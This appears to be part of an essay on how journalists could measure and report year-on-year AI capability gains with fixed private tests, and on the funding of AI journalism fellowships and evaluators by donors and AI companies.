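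Readers would probably understand a familiar task better than an index. *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best models now win more than 90% of runs of the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* at its basic difficulty, whereas half a year earlier models struggled to beat it. Even readers who have never played the game can understand that improvement.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) makes a similar comparison with human participants. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a piece of AI training software run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. That is a 1.8-times speed-up between models released about four months apart. This was a pilot on a single task,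 so it doesn't show that the newer model is 1.8 times better in general.

A newsroom could do something simpler. Suppose a reporter collects 100 made-up household budgets, each with receipts to sort and a total to work out. The reporter gives them to the best model available and keeps the answers. A year later, the new best model gets the same budgets, and someone who doesn't know which model produced which answers marks both sets. The report might read:

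> This year's best model got 81 of 100 household budgets right, compared with 62 for last year's. Allowing for chance, the real improvement is probably between 7 and 31 percentage points. The test covers only budgets, so it doesn't show how much better the model is at other work.

A test of only 20 budgets would be too small, because the same percentages would be compatible with no improvement. The reporter should also keep the budgets private, because a company could otherwise train its next model on them. The test shouldn't include only budgets that the old model got wrong, because a model that fails at random would do better on those the second time even if it hadn't improved.

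The comparison should also include a human standard, because a model can improve a lot and still fall short of what people need, as Hong's test of office work found. A report that gives both the gain and the shortfall would be harder to dismiss as hype. Garance Burke, who worked on the Associated Press's guidelines for covering AI, told the Reuters Institute that reporters should move away from "breathless, first-in-class, best-in-class" coverage. A year-on-year test avoids such coverage almost automatically, because the story is about the difference between two models and it doesn't matter much which company is ahead.

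This approach will probably fail for lack of patience. The first test takes work and produces no story about change until a year later, when the reporter may have another job.

### More specialist reporters

Reporters who cover AI full time are the most likely to keep such a test going. In *The media reckons with AGI*, published in late 2024, Shakeel Hashim of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism recommends that newsrooms stop dismissing talk of artificial general intelligence as a marketing stunt, expand AI coverage significantly, and examine what a world with such systems could or should look like. He compares the situation to climate change, which he thinks journalists took decades to treat seriously enough after the scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about it in 1988.

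In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (Filan, 2025), Hashim accepts that AI researchers could be wrong about timing, as others have been before. He calls reporters' scepticism justified, but wants them to explore hypotheticals, such as what powerful AI would mean for the economy if it arrived in two years. He says the main obstacle is money, because plenty of people could do this work well if somebody paid them.

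These recommendations are sensible, but only the second has much to do with incremental gains. A newspaper could take artificial general intelligence seriously, publish thoughtful articles about its effects on war and inequality, and still never tell readers how much better this year's models are than last year's.

The Tarbell Center pays for some of the expansion. Its fellows train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine, on salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or more for senior fellows, according to its *Fellowship* page. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) reports that *Time* had hosted four fellows and that fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Semafor, which published Tani's article, had ended its own arrangement after several weeks without running any of the fellow's work.

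The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces another scheme, in which nine journalists from five continents will each get up to $25,000 to investigate AI's present effects, such as government surveillance. The Center complains that technology companies are "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Its fellows may do excellent work on AI without covering the pace of progress.

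All of this shows that money can produce stories, but not that readers noticed or remembered them. The same is true of an older fellowship for reporting on climate change, which produced more than 100 stories. MIT News reports that some newsrooms then put more resources into the subject and that some fellows moved to energy and environment beats. This suggests that the fellowship had a lasting effect on journalists, but it doesn't show whether it affected audiences.

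Funders could test this at little extra cost. If 20 local newsrooms wanted a fellow and there was money for ten, the funder could choose the ten by lottery, then survey readers in all 20 areas a year later about how quickly they think AI is changing and how much they care. With so few newsrooms, the survey could detect only a large effect, but it would still be better evidence than a list of articles. Extra reporters might also add little. In a review reproduced on Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the area needs more investment, because there is more technology reporting every day.

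### Is this campaigning?

Many journalists would object that keeping a subject in the news on purpose is a campaigner's job. The objection has some force, since an editor who decides to cover the pace of AI every quarter is judging it more important than whatever else could have filled the space, usually because of a belief about where AI is heading.

Reporting a measured trend doesn't commit a newspaper to a forecast or a policy. It can report rising unemployment without predicting a depression or calling for a tax cut. Likewise, a reader can accept that models succeed at a task twice as often as they did a year ago and still think that progress will stop next year, that it will make everyone rich, or that governments should slow it down. An accurate figure is as useful to people who think AI is overrated as it is to people who fear it.

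The best safeguard against campaigning is for an outlet to commit in advance to publishing every result. A shrinking year-on-year gain should get the same space as a growing one. An outlet is campaigning if it drops the series when progress slows, or if it started the series only because the numbers looked frightening.

### Who pays for the figures and the stories?

That safeguard is less convincing because most of the money comes from people with a stake in the answer. Manifund lists about $26 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that considers AI both very promising and a source of unprecedented risks. The same foundation is by far the largest donor on Epoch AI's *Funders* page, with grants totaling about $48 million. One donor therefore pays for much of the best-known public measurement of AI progress and for many of the reporters who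 might write about it.

AI companies also provide funding. Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it holds some AI shares in a diversified portfolio. It says it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and that it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. METR received no payment for evaluating Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In September 2026, OpenAI promised another $10 million to an AI fellowship programme for local news, half of it in credits for OpenAI products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

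Company funding and donor funding may both favour evidence of fast progress. A company selling a model wants its improvement to look impressive, and a donor worried about AI has reason to want it to look alarming, so a steep trend line suits both. This doesn't show that anyone has distorted a figure, but it makes agreement between companies and their critics about fast progress weaker evidence than it seems. Sceptics should therefore be able to check the data themselves. Public funding for a statistics office would reduce the problem, though a government that wants to win an AI race would also have a preference about what the figures show.

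Tarbell says it keeps a strict firewall between its donors and its fellows' work and never directs coverage. Critics still object, as in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The sums have since grown. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell will spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027. The first grant is $480,000 for a video podcast from the American broadcaster NPR, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

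Newsrooms can at least disclose relevant funding before someone else points it out. A Tarbell fellow wrote an NBC News story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, warns about AI risks and had given Tarbell $150,000 for reporting grants, according to the institute's *Tarbell* (2025) page. NBC added a note about the connection only after OpenAI complained in 2025.
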